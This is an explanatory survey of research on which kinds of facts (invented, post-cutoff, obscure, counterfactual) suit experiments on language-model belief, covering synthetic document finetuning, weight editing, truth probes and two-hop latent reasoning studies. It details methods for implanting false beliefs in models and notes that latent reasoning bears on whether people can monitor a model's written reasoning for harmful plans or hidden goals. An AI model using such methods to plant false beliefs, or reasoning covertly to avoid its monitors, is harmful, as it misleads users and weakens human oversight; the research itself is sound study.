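# Choosing the facts for experiments on what language models believe

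## The four kinds of fact and how they differ

A large language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next in a passage. It writes an answer by repeating that step. These models answer factual questions well enough that researchers now study what they take to be true, whether their answers match it, and what happens when someone tries to change it.

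Researchers call any statement under test a "fact", though many of these statements are false. The four kinds are statements the experimenters make up, events from after the model's training data end, true details that few people ever wrote down, and false versions of things the model has already learned. The training data contain very different amounts of text about each kind, and some kinds are more believable to the model than others, so the same experiment can succeed with one kind and fail with another.

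### What a test of belief measures

Saying that a model believes something describes a pattern in what it does. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses the word to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes the statement. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) also requires the model to apply the statement in tasks only loosely connected with it, hold on to it under challenge, and represent it internally in a similar way to ordinary knowledge. Neither usage implies that the model experiences conviction or anything else.

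The usual score is the belief rate, the share of a model's answers that fit the tested statement rather than its rival. To test the statement that cakes bake at 450°F against the ordinary 350°F, Slocum and colleagues asked the model for a web page with a recipe, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out. A second language model judged which temperature each answer fitted, and the researchers skipped answers that left the matter open. Sutradhar and Roger put the statement in the model's prompt and score more strictly. They count an answer as a failure if it cites the prompt as its source, because they want the model to assert the statement as its own knowledge.

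Direct questions alone are weak evidence of what a model believes. In *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a replication posted on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, the model Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on all four standard sets of questions when a prompt told it to pretend that a false claim about honey was true. Two stress prompts made almost no difference to that score. Slocum and colleagues also tried a pretend prompt, but the score dropped when they told the model to scrutinise its own reasoning.

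Training on false documents can also change a model's answers more than its decisions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents for a card game called Guess the Capital. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer 95.8 to 100% of the time. In the game, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models with matched truthful training.

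Results like these lead some researchers to study the model's internal states. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling such a state belief-like. It should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across rephrasings and negations, and uniform across subjects. The model should also use it, so that altering the state alters the output. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against these conditions and found that the states in large models were accurate and used, but only moderately coherent. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, leave open whether a language model has a single set of beliefs or expresses those of different agents depending on context.

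### How facts get into a model, and how researchers look for them

Developers give a model most of its knowledge in pretraining. They show it the opening of a passage, have it predict what comes next, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. They repeat this across a large part of the internet. The training cutoff is the date at which this text ends, and the weights hold no information about later events unless someone adds it. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, selected dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, and experimenters use it to teach a model new statements.

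Knowledge editing covers every method of changing what a model takes to be true. The simplest is to state the new fact in the prompt, which doesn't change the weights. Weight editing changes them directly. Hase and colleagues describe its standard form, in which a fact is a triple (*s*, *r*, *o*) of subject, relation and object, such as (Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*). The edit changes the model's output for a matching prompt from an old object to a new one. Some methods try to change only the components associated with that fact.

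Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) takes more steps. Researchers write several paragraphs describing a world where the chosen statement is true. A language model turns the description into thousands of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that treat the statement as true, and the researchers train the target model on these as if they were more pretraining text. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per statement, each about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages because otherwise the model brought up the new fact when answering unrelated questions. In their tests, SDF implanted statements more deeply than prompting or weight editing did, but statements that contradicted basic world knowledge stayed brittle.

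Out-of-context reasoning is drawing a conclusion from facts learned in training that are absent from the prompt. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) uses the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" at once, without writing out the year 1989, has presumably combined two facts internally. In the inductive kind, a model trained on many scattered facts can state the pattern behind them. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), the first experiments used fictional chatbots. After finetuning on descriptions of one called Pangolin, which speaks German, the model answered in German when the prompt cast it as Pangolin. Evans can call it only probable that models have not memorised the Swift answer, but memorisation is hardly a concern with a chatbot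 invented for the experiment.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a sentence. It uses only these activations to sort statements that the model represents as true from those it represents as false. What it learns depends heavily on the training statements. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on any usable list of settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. In earlier work, they examined a probe that had separated true from false common facts with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, because the probe had learned a property that coincided with truth in the original list.

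### Four regimes and five properties

These experiments use four kinds of fact, called fact regimes. An invented fact is about a person, place or thing made up for the experiment. One example is the Ondari River, a name Sutradhar and Roger use to check whether a finetuned model can still tell real things from unreal ones. A post-cutoff fact is a true or false statement about an event dated after the end of the model's training data. An obscure true fact appears rarely in the training data. A counterfactual fact is a false statement that contradicts something the model learned.

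The counterfactual regime includes claims that vary widely in plausibility. Slocum and colleagues divide these claims into false events from before the cutoff ("In 2022, Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf"), subtle technical falsehoods, and egregious falsehoods ("Gravity follows an inverse cube law"). A few different news reports could easily have led a model to believe the claim about the golfer, but the claim about gravity contradicts much of physics.

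Well-known fiction, such as Hogwarts, differs from invented facts because the model has read a great deal about it. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this difference in 21 models. They filled a prompt with 100 statements, either familiar fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") or invented ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"), and then asked about true statements. With invented cities in the prompt, the median model stopped accepting about half of the true city locations it had accepted before (0.51 and 0.53 for two styles of made-up name). The figure was 0.27 with familiar fiction, and 0.17 with statements that are true within their own stories. The gap was similar for word definitions and weaker for medical statements.

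Each kind of fact combines several properties that could in principle vary separately. The most obvious is whether the statement is true. Pretraining exposure is the amount of pretraining text about the fact, including text that denies it. Prior plausibility is how likely the statement is according to the model before the experiment changes anything. A statement may also contradict the model's stored knowledge, in which case the model already has a competing answer.

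Finally, statements differ in their links to other facts. Hase and colleagues ask where the British prime minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street. Nothing settles the question, so nobody can say what a model that accepted the change should answer. The links also mattered in *What happens when you train models on false facts*, which used SDF to implant beliefs in Llama models. In the 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs shifted in the expected direction, but control beliefs that should have stayed the same also shifted. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the control beliefs were more stable, but the change did not always spread to related beliefs.

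| Fact regime | Truth in the world | Pretraining exposure | Prior plausibility | Contradicts stored knowledge? | Links to other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | No real subject for it to be true of | None for the names; plenty for the type of sentence | Depends on the wording | No, unless it also involves something real | Only those the experimenter writes |
| Post-cutoff | True or false | None for the event; often much for the people and places in it | Varies; often high | Usually not, though an older answer may be out of date | Many, to real people and earlier events |
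| Obscure true | True | Low, but rarely known to be zero | Varies | Usually not; a wrong guess may compete | Real but thinly documented |
| Counterfactual | False | Usually high for the true version | From conceivable to absurd | Yes | Many, and the change unsettles them |

### One relation in all four regimes

Take the relation "X chaired Y" and a model whose training data end in December 2023.

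- Invented: Ilva Torrund chaired the Quellmar Tidal Commission in 2020.
- Post-cutoff: Raila Odinga chaired the African Union Commission in April 2025.
- Obscure true: Amara Essy chaired the African Union Commission in 2002.
- Counterfactual: Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma chaired the African Union Commission in 2020.

The true and false statements differ in almost everything but their grammar. Moussa Faki Mahamat chaired the African Union Commission in 2020, and the model has probably read this many times. The false statement, that Dlamini-Zuma chaired it that year, is conceivable because she had held the post until 2017. But in 2020 she was a minister in the South African government, and a model that accepted the false statement would have to reconcile it with that.

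The Odinga statement is false too, since Mahmoud Ali Youssouf of Djibouti won the election in February 2025. The model's training data includes plenty about Odinga, a veteran Kenyan politician, but nothing about the result. If the question leaves out the date, the model's stored answer will be Faki, which is merely out of date. Essy was interim chair in the Commission's first months. The model may have learned his name from a few lists of office-holders, or it may answer with a better-known successor, and an experimenter cannot easily tell beforehand which.

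A statement about an invented person is not always an invented fact. No real fact contradicts the claim that Torrund chairs the Quellmar commission, and nothing follows from it unless the experimenter decides what does. But the claim that she chaired the African Union Commission in 2020 is counterfactual, because Faki held that post at the time.

Suppose that after finetuning the model accepts the statement about Torrund and rejects the one about Dlamini-Zuma. The cause could be the stored answer (Faki), the low plausibility of a sitting minister running a continental body, the number of connected facts that would have to change, or how often the model has read the names. The two statements differ in all of these ways, so comparing them cannot separate the explanations. Likewise, a difference between any two regimes may come from any property on which they differ.

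Published results for post-cutoff facts differ by training method, so the label alone can easily mislead. Among the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues implanted with SDF, the post-cutoff ones were among the hardest to tell from genuine knowledge by probing. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained a single model to believe whatever statement appears in a tagged part of its prompt, and their method did worse than SDF on every evaluation of post-cutoff statements. Their explanation is that the model has no prior knowledge of the events and so attributes the statement to the prompt. If they are right, the model's lack of exposure to the events means that no existing belief competes with the statement, but it also makes it harder for the model to present the statement as something it already knew.

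### Exposure and plausibility come apart

Exposure and plausibility are the easiest pair to confuse because they tend to rise together. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) reports a significant correlation between the elicited frequency of a statement and the odds that a model classifies it as not false. However, the fact regimes include many cases where one is high and the other is low.

A model can find a claim plausible without having read it. Slocum and colleagues used the false statement that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025, after the model's training cutoff. They started this group of statements from newsworthy true events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. Because news tends to be surprising, the false versions, in which the event did not happen, seemed more likely than the truth, and the unedited model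 often favored them.

The reverse case is the claim that the moon is made of cheese, which Hase and colleagues use as an example of an edit whose consequences nobody could list. The claim appears often in English text, largely in jokes and stories, but a competent model should still give it almost no probability. Popular myths also appear often, but partly in text that corrects them.

Dies and colleagues found the same split when they estimated familiarity from the probability each model gave to the final words of a statement. On average, false statements about real things, such as one placing the Indonesian city of Palembang in the Dominican Republic, ranked as more familiar than statements from well-known fiction. Hardly any documents can have made that claim about Palembang, but the name of a real country is a likely ending for a sentence about where a city is, whether or not the model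 has read the claim.

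## Deciding which explanation the facts must rule out

The first step in designing one of these experiments, before looking for facts, is to list what else could produce the hoped-for result. If a model affirms after training that Indonesia withdrew its BRICS application, the training may be the cause, or the model may already have leaned that way. Using a statement that the model firmly rejected before training rules out the second explanation.

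The table gives the main rival explanation in four common types of study.

| Study type | Hoped-for result | Main rival explanation | Facts that exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief implantation | The model treats a false statement as true after training | The model found the statement likely before training | Statements with a low belief rate before training |
| Knowledge editing | The model takes a new fact to be true | The edit changed the reply to one question and little else | Facts whose consequences differ under the old and new answers |
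| Honesty | The model states something it knows to be false | The model is mistaken | Facts the model reliably gets right when it has no reason to lie |
| Out-of-context reasoning | The model draws a conclusion from separate facts | The model read the conclusion in pretraining | Facts whose conclusion appears nowhere in the pretraining text |

Some rival explanations can't be ruled out by any choice of facts. A model can pretend to believe almost anything, so experimenters have to deal with pretence through their questions and scoring. A type of fact that rules out one explanation may also allow another. In research on two-hop questions, for example, a team drew too strong a conclusion from invented facts and later corrected it with another experiment.

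### Shortcuts in two-hop questions

A two-hop question takes two facts to answer. "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but does not appear in the question. Models do well on such questions when they can use chain of thought, writing out the intermediate steps before the answer. The test is harder when they must answer immediately and so have to work out the bridge internally.

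Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) studied the harder test in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* because it could matter for human oversight. If models had to write down even a two-step inference, they would probably also have to write down the longer reasoning behind a harmful plan, and people could monitor it.

A correct answer doesn't show that a model combined facts. Many web pages mention "Imagine" and Ono together, so a model can learn to go straight from the song to her. Researchers call this a factual shortcut. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a test in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed these shortcuts.

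The same links can mislead people who study knowledge editing. Suppose an edit changes the performer of "Imagine" to someone else. The model's answer about the performer's spouse should change too, but a direct link from the song to Yoko Ono would survive the edit. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes erasing the neurons that carry such links. Without checking for these links, an experimenter could blame the editing method for a failure caused by the choice of question.

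Filtering the questions helps only partly. Balesni and colleagues tested 19 models on real-world two-hop questions. They counted only questions where the model knew both facts, and dropped any it could still answer with the starting entity or the first relation left out. The models still did much better with written reasoning than without it. However, the correct answers given without written reasoning may include memorised ones, because nobody can reliably search a whole pretraining corpus for documents that reveal the answer.

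Another approach is to make the memorised answer wrong. *CRiT-QA* (2026), a set of multi-hop test questions, does this with chains of counterfactual facts. A model that relies on memory then fails, but a model that reasons well might also fail if it can't set aside what it learned.

### Combining two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues ruled out the shortcut by inventing both facts. They generated 693 triplets of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. For convenience, they chose names that Llama 3 encodes as a single token, so many are ordinary words. Llama 3's pretraining data included these words many times in other senses, but not the invented facts.

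The researchers used 450 of the triplets for demonstration and kept 243 for testing. For each demonstration triplet, the training data contained both single facts and the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered once with written reasoning and once without. For each test triplet, it contained only the two single facts, in separate documents. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question and answer, for a total of 68,580 pairs (450 × 4 × 30 plus 243 × 2 × 30). The demonstrations were meant to teach the model a general method of combining facts that it could apply to the test triplets.

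They finetuned two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance on the combined questions.

A model may make the right answer more probable without ranking it first, so accuracy alone could have missed a weak ability. The researchers also measured the loss, which falls as a model gives the correct answer more probability. For Llama and Qwen, the loss was about the same for correct answers as for answers taken at random from other questions.

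Before concluding that the facts were the cause, the researchers tested two other explanations. A model runs its layers in a fixed order, so it can combine two facts only if it looks up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birth city. If facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, so bad ordering alone would still leave accuracy near 50%. The researchers forced the right order anyway by training earlier layers on the spouses and later layers on the birth cities. In a separate experiment, they added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge internally. Neither change produced correct answers on the test triplets.

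When both facts were in the same training document, Llama 3 8B answered above chance without written reasoning. It also did so with no finetuning when the prompt contained the facts for the target triplet and ten others. But the success with shared documents is weaker evidence than it seems, because Russ and Showing occur close together and the model can learn to associate them directly, as Balesni and colleagues point out. They had invented the facts to avoid this shortcut. When they placed facts about three other triplets between the two facts, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten other triplets, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss remained slightly better than for random answers.

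### Spurious success and spurious failure

The first version of the paper, *The Two-Hop Curse* by Balesni, Korbak and Evans, appeared in November 2024, before the team had tried combining an invented fact with a real one. They concluded that language models lack a general ability to combine facts without written reasoning. They suggested that this limitation might be fundamental, and that if it were severe, a model would be less likely to be able to pursue hidden goals.

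The later version withdraws that conclusion and warns of two opposite errors. In a spurious success, the model answers correctly from memory or by a shortcut, and the experimenter mistakes this for reasoning. Natural facts, which are true facts the model learned in pretraining, carry this risk. In a spurious failure, the model has an ability, but the artificial setup prevents the model from showing it. Invented facts carry this risk because the model learns them in a short finetuning run and may store them differently from what it learned in pretraining.

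Moving from natural to invented facts therefore replaced one error, spurious success, with another, spurious failure. The first version guarded against spurious success because a model could score above chance only by combining the facts, but it had no comparable protection against spurious failure. Good performance with written reasoning showed that the model had learned the facts in a usable form, but not that it could use them in the way the test required.

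### One invented fact and one natural fact

To get around this, Balesni and colleagues built 17 half-natural datasets, each with about 20 facts that link made-up people to real things. In one, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They finetuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on these facts and then asked about properties of the real thing, such as what year Hassan-Virtanen's favorite language was released or who created it. Answering requires both the invented fact and a natural one, and no pretraining document can connect the person to the answer because she was made up for the experiment.

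Across the 17 datasets and 63 types of question, average accuracy was over 99% on the invented facts alone and about 65% on the natural facts alone. On questions that combined an invented fact with a natural one, accuracy without written reasoning averaged about 20%, though it varied substantially with the kind of thing involved. It was almost zero when both facts were invented. The model knew the natural fact only about 65% of the time, so if all the correct answers came from cases where it knew both facts, it combined them successfully about three times in ten.

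Some of those answers could still be guesses. Balesni and colleagues compared the loss on correct answers with the loss on answers shuffled between questions, and found that the correct ones were clearly more probable. This rules out a model that simply favors common answers, but not one that guesses from clues in the names. In one of their examples, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a very common Finnish surname, so a model could guess the country without having learned the fact. Experimenters can detect such clues by asking the same questions before finetuning, or remove them by pairing people with countries at random. Clues in names are unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because a surname doesn't help a model guess someone's favorite programming language.

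One genuine success in the half-natural test is enough to refute the claim that these models cannot combine facts internally. The test can't show why the models failed to combine two invented facts, because the two experiments differed in the number of facts, the wording of the questions and the training settings, as well as in the kind of fact. In preliminary tests, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not explain the gap. The half-natural results also come from a single 8-billion-parameter model.

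### Why the natural fact helps

Models could answer the half-natural questions, which each depend on a finetuned fact, so finetuning doesn't just store facts in an unusable form. Balesni and colleagues noticed this and offered a different hypothesis about the bridge. A model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, and to use "Hay" as an input when it learns Hay's birth city. Nothing in training requires the two internal versions of Hay to match, so the model may be unable to use the result of the first lookup in the second. Scala is different because pretraining text uses it in both roles many times.

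Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested a similar idea in a small model trained from scratch on symbolic facts. The model learned each fact individually, but the training data combined only some of them into two-hop examples. It handled new combinations if the second fact had appeared in two-hop examples, even if the first had not. If the model had learned the second fact only on its own, it failed however long it was trained.

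The researchers' explanation is that when a model learns single facts, the lower layers already find the answer, so the upper layers learn only to turn it into output, not to look anything up. When the researchers trained the upper layers to do such lookups, performance on the failing combinations improved a great deal.

This suggests another explanation for the half-natural result. Pretraining may have helped because the model had already used facts about Scala as the second step in a chain of reasoning. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) most directly test whether pretraining is enough without this practice. They invented 100,000 people, gave each a biography, a friend and an enemy, and taught small models about them in pretraining rather than finetuning. In their standard setup, the models correctly answered about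 97% of questions on single facts but only about 1% of two-hop questions.

They then added text to the pretraining data that combined facts about some of the people. With the best mixture, accuracy on two-hop questions about these people rose to 76%, even for those left out of the finetuning questions. For people who had never appeared in combined text, it stayed at 1 or 2% with all nine kinds of added text. The largest model tested had 774 million parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for much larger models. But the results are strong evidence against the idea that learning a fact in pretraining is enough to make it usable in reasoning.

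A model may fail to answer even simple questions about facts it learned in pretraining. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models memorised biographies almost perfectly in pretraining, but after finetuning on questions about some of the people, they could answer almost no questions about the others. They answered more when the pretraining text varied the wording of the biographies.

A comparison that keeps the bridge familiar and invents the second fact is more useful to an experimenter. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024), whose design inspired the half-natural test, made this comparison with OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model. In one dataset, the invented fact came first. For example, the invented fact was that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and the question was what language people in his city speak.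 In the other dataset, the invented fact came second. There, the invented fact was that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, and the question was who is the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple.

Feng and colleagues scored the model by how many wrong options it ranked above the right one. When the invented fact came first, the average was 0. When it came second, the average was 1.8, compared with 9.5 for the model's original weights. An invented second fact is therefore harder to use, but the model can still make some use of it, at least with a bridge as familiar as Tokyo. This is a better result than the small symbolic model of Zhang and colleagues would suggest. However, the ranking score is more forgiving than accuracy, and the effect often appeared only at certain learning rates.

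They also tested how much a fact's location in the model matters. When they froze the first 24 layers and finetuned only the last eight, the model learned the facts perfectly but could hardly use them as the first step of an inference. When they froze the last eight layers instead, it learned the facts just as well but could hardly use them as the second step. So finetuned facts can be stored where a model can recall them but not reason with them. This does cause spurious failures, even though forcing the right order did not help with the two invented facts in the other experiment.

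A recall test would not have revealed the problem in either case. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found that the same problem affects natural facts. They took relations that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary label, so that European places became "crab" and Asian ones "zebra". After finetuning a model on some of the places, they checked whether it gave the right label to the others, such as "crab" for Munich after training on "crab" for Paris.

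The 11 models did this well for some of the 70 relations and badly for others. Within each model, success correlated strongly (0.87 to 0.92) with how well a linear probe could read the original answer from the model's activations before finetuning. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers accounted for recall accuracy, the number of answers and training examples, and how often the names occurred in pretraining text. Someone choosing natural facts for a half-natural test should therefore check whether a linear probe can read the answers, as well as whether the model can state them.

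### Natural facts in unlikely combinations

Experimenters can also avoid memorised answers by combining natural facts in ways that nobody has had a reason to write about. Greenblatt (2026) built a dataset of such questions for *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year found by adding the atomic number of rubidium to 1900. A model will have learned that rubidium is element 37, and probably who won in 1937, but its training data is unlikely to contain the two facts together. Greenblatt also chose questions with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

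Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and the much older GPT-4 answered 9.7%. For Gemini and Opus, the prompts listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gave the models room for extra computation but no useful information. Without the numbers, Gemini scored 46% and Opus 17%. Users cannot switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly and put the chance that this seriously inflated the score at a bit under 10%.

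These results make it look even more likely that the conclusion of *The Two-Hop Curse* came from the particular facts and models it used. The choice of natural facts mattered here too. When Greenblatt kept only facts that seemed more prominent, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. A model's average score on one set of natural facts therefore doesn't measure its general ability to combine facts.

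### Checking whether a failure comes from the facts

A model may fail a two-hop test because it is too weak for the task. Putting both facts in the prompt is an easy way to check, since the model then doesn't have to recall either one. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of the series that studied memorised biographies, tested 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and said which of them shared a birth year with each of three others. It then asked when one of those others was born. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. If such a model also failed with finetuned facts, we couldn't infer anything from that failure about how finetuning stores them.

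Llama 3 8B passed a test of this kind with the invented spouses and cities, which is why its failure after finetuning is informative. But passing on one type of question doesn't guarantee passing on others. When *Composition Collapse* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct all the facts it needed in the prompt, the model solved 94 to 97% of chains about spatial relations, 73 to 79% of chains about family relations, and none of the chains that required adding numerical offsets. The prompt check should therefore use the same relations and question wording as the experiment.

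## What happens when one experiment uses several kinds of fact

The two-hop studies tested different kinds of fact in separate experiments, which also differed in other ways. A fairer comparison gives several kinds of fact the same training and tests. Three teams have done this, and their results seem to disagree. One found post-cutoff facts among the easiest to implant, another found them among the hardest, and the third found that it hardly mattered whether a fact was about something real or made up.

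### Twenty-four false facts in four categories

Slocum and colleagues worked with 24 false facts, which they sorted into four categories by how difficult they expected the implanting to be.

| Category | Number | Examples | Fact regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Western intelligence faked the Berlin Wall; honeybees can fly faster than 80 mph | Counterfactual |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until age three or four; Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air | Counterfactual |
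| Before cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022; the Jedek language died out in March 2022 | Counterfactual |
| After cutoff | 5 | The Assad regime crushed the uprising of December 2024; the US never imposed the tariffs it announced in April 2025 | Post-cutoff |

Three of the four categories belong to the counterfactual regime, and none consists of invented facts. Some claims contain made-up details, such as a researcher called Elena Marconi who studied the habits of financial traders, or a third main island of New Zealand with a capital called Meridian. But these claims are about things the model has read about, and the details often contradict what it has read. The experiment therefore can't show how well a model learns facts about a subject entirely new to it.

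The categories differ in scope as well as plausibility. The before-cutoff and post-cutoff facts are single news events, while most of the egregious ones are general claims about science, geography or history that, if true, would change many other facts. The egregious facts also vary in how much they contradict. One is that 2+2 gives different results in different places, which contradicts arithmetic. Another is that programmers widely use a comment reading "ignore below", which is false but contradicts no basic science.

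Each fact came with several paragraphs of background. For instance, if the fact is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the background can state whether the year would have a different length. This helps with a problem raised by Hase and colleagues: for many edits, nobody can say what else should change as a result. It also means that the models learned a coherent story rather than a single sentence.

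Anyone reusing the facts should check the published list first. It describes some post-cutoff events, such as the attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, as they really happened, whereas in the false versions such events did not happen.

### Three ways to implant them

The researchers implanted the facts one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, by prompting, by weight editing and by SDF. For prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation), and the researchers kept the most effective one.

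For weight editing, the researchers used AlphaEdit, which replaces one object with another in a short factual sentence, so they first had to split each background description into single claims. This format suits "cakes bake at 350°F" better than the margin by which Kansas voters passed an amendment. The model could not connect short sentences into one story, but with long sentences AlphaEdit tied the change to the surrounding words instead of the subject. AlphaEdit's poor results therefore partly reflect the choice of facts, and it would have had a better chance of working with facts that fit in a single sentence.

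### Results by category

Practical tasks, questions about direct consequences, and rough numerical estimates tested whether a model could do more with a fact than repeat it. Prompting and SDF did well on these tests, except with egregious facts, while AlphaEdit did poorly. Some beliefs implanted by SDF also affected answers to distantly related questions. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. High scores on the post-cutoff facts are weaker evidence, since the unedited model already favored many of the false versions.

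The difference between prompting and SDF showed when the researchers challenged the models. They told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that took the false fact for granted. They also had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the false fact. One said the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, then, when asked what was false in that answer, said 59% of voters had rejected it.

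SDF models mostly kept to the false version in every category except the egregious one, where the result could depend on the question. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Changes to the training also affected egregious facts differently from the rest:

- **Number of documents.** Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, but egregious facts went on benefiting from more.
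- **Variety of documents.** The researchers kept the amount of training constant and reduced the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000. The more plausible facts did not suffer, while belief in the "ignore below" comment fell from 80% to 50%.
- **Warnings.** They put a notice at the top of every document, which stated that it was synthetic and that its purpose was to make models believe something false. The notice reduced belief only in egregious facts.
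- **Added prompting.** They gave SDF models the persuasive system prompt as well. Belief rose slightly for subtle and before-cutoff facts and fell considerably for egregious ones.

The result for warnings shows how the choice of facts can produce or hide an effect. A team that used only egregious facts would conclude that labelling false documents protects a model from them, while a team that used only plausible facts would conclude that the label does nothing.

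Extra reasoning made little difference. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the facts and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It switched between the true claim and the false one partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious facts and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

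### What the probes found

Behaviour can't show whether a model has only learned to act as if a fact were true, so Slocum and colleagues also looked at its activations. They trained a standard probe on 200 true and false statements about ordinary things, such as whether a named organisation is a company or an artist, and then applied it to the implanted facts. They counted a success only if the probe labelled the false version true and the true version false.

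Judged by the probe, both prompting and SDF succeeded with all but the most egregious facts. This result calls for caution, because prompted models gave up the same claims under pressure. If the model marks an implanted fact in a way that never occurred in the probe's training statements, the probe can fail to detect the marking.

The researchers therefore built an adversarial probe, which they trained on implanted facts too. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. With 20 more facts that they had not implanted, this made 60 topics. They trained the probe on 59 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe could do well only if a single direction in the model's activations separated truth from falsehood in all three groups.

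It detected most of the implanted falsehoods, including those SDF implanted in the egregious and subtle categories. But it missed all five post-cutoff facts and three of the five pre-cutoff facts. Slocum and colleagues take a high error rate as a sign that the model believes the facts, and high accuracy as a sign that the model's activations still track the truth regardless of its output.

With only five facts in each category, chance could easily produce the gap between five misses and three. The misses on post-cutoff facts may also be due as much to how plausible the false versions were as to the training. The three misses on pre-cutoff facts are more impressive, because the false versions of those facts contradicted what the model had read.

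### Why the probe needed implanted truths

If the researchers had implanted only falsehoods, the probe could have succeeded by detecting that the model had recently learned a statement from synthetic documents, without measuring anything about truth. The 20 implanted truths came from the same document pipeline, so a probe that relied on signs of recent training would label them false and lose accuracy.

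Slocum and colleagues also ran the experiment without the implanted truths. The probe then detected the before-cutoff falsehoods better, although two of the five still largely passed as true. It still missed every post-cutoff fact. A trace of the training itself was therefore part of what separated the before-cutoff facts from ordinary knowledge.

Even with this control, a detectable difference need not mean disbelief. The researchers broke the probe's direction down into interpretable features. Some responded to conspiracy theories and false geography, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something was normal or unusual. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this. Documents about a strange falsehood may well use more of these words than documents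 about an ordinary truth. In that case the implanted truths would not remove the difference, and the model could store a fact as surprising and still accept it.

Similar evidence comes from models trained without measures to keep the implanted fact from coming up too often. The models sometimes named the implanted fact when asked which false claim someone had recently taught them, and they named it about as often when asked which true claim they had recently learned. The fact's prominence in the models therefore had little to do with whether they took it to be true.

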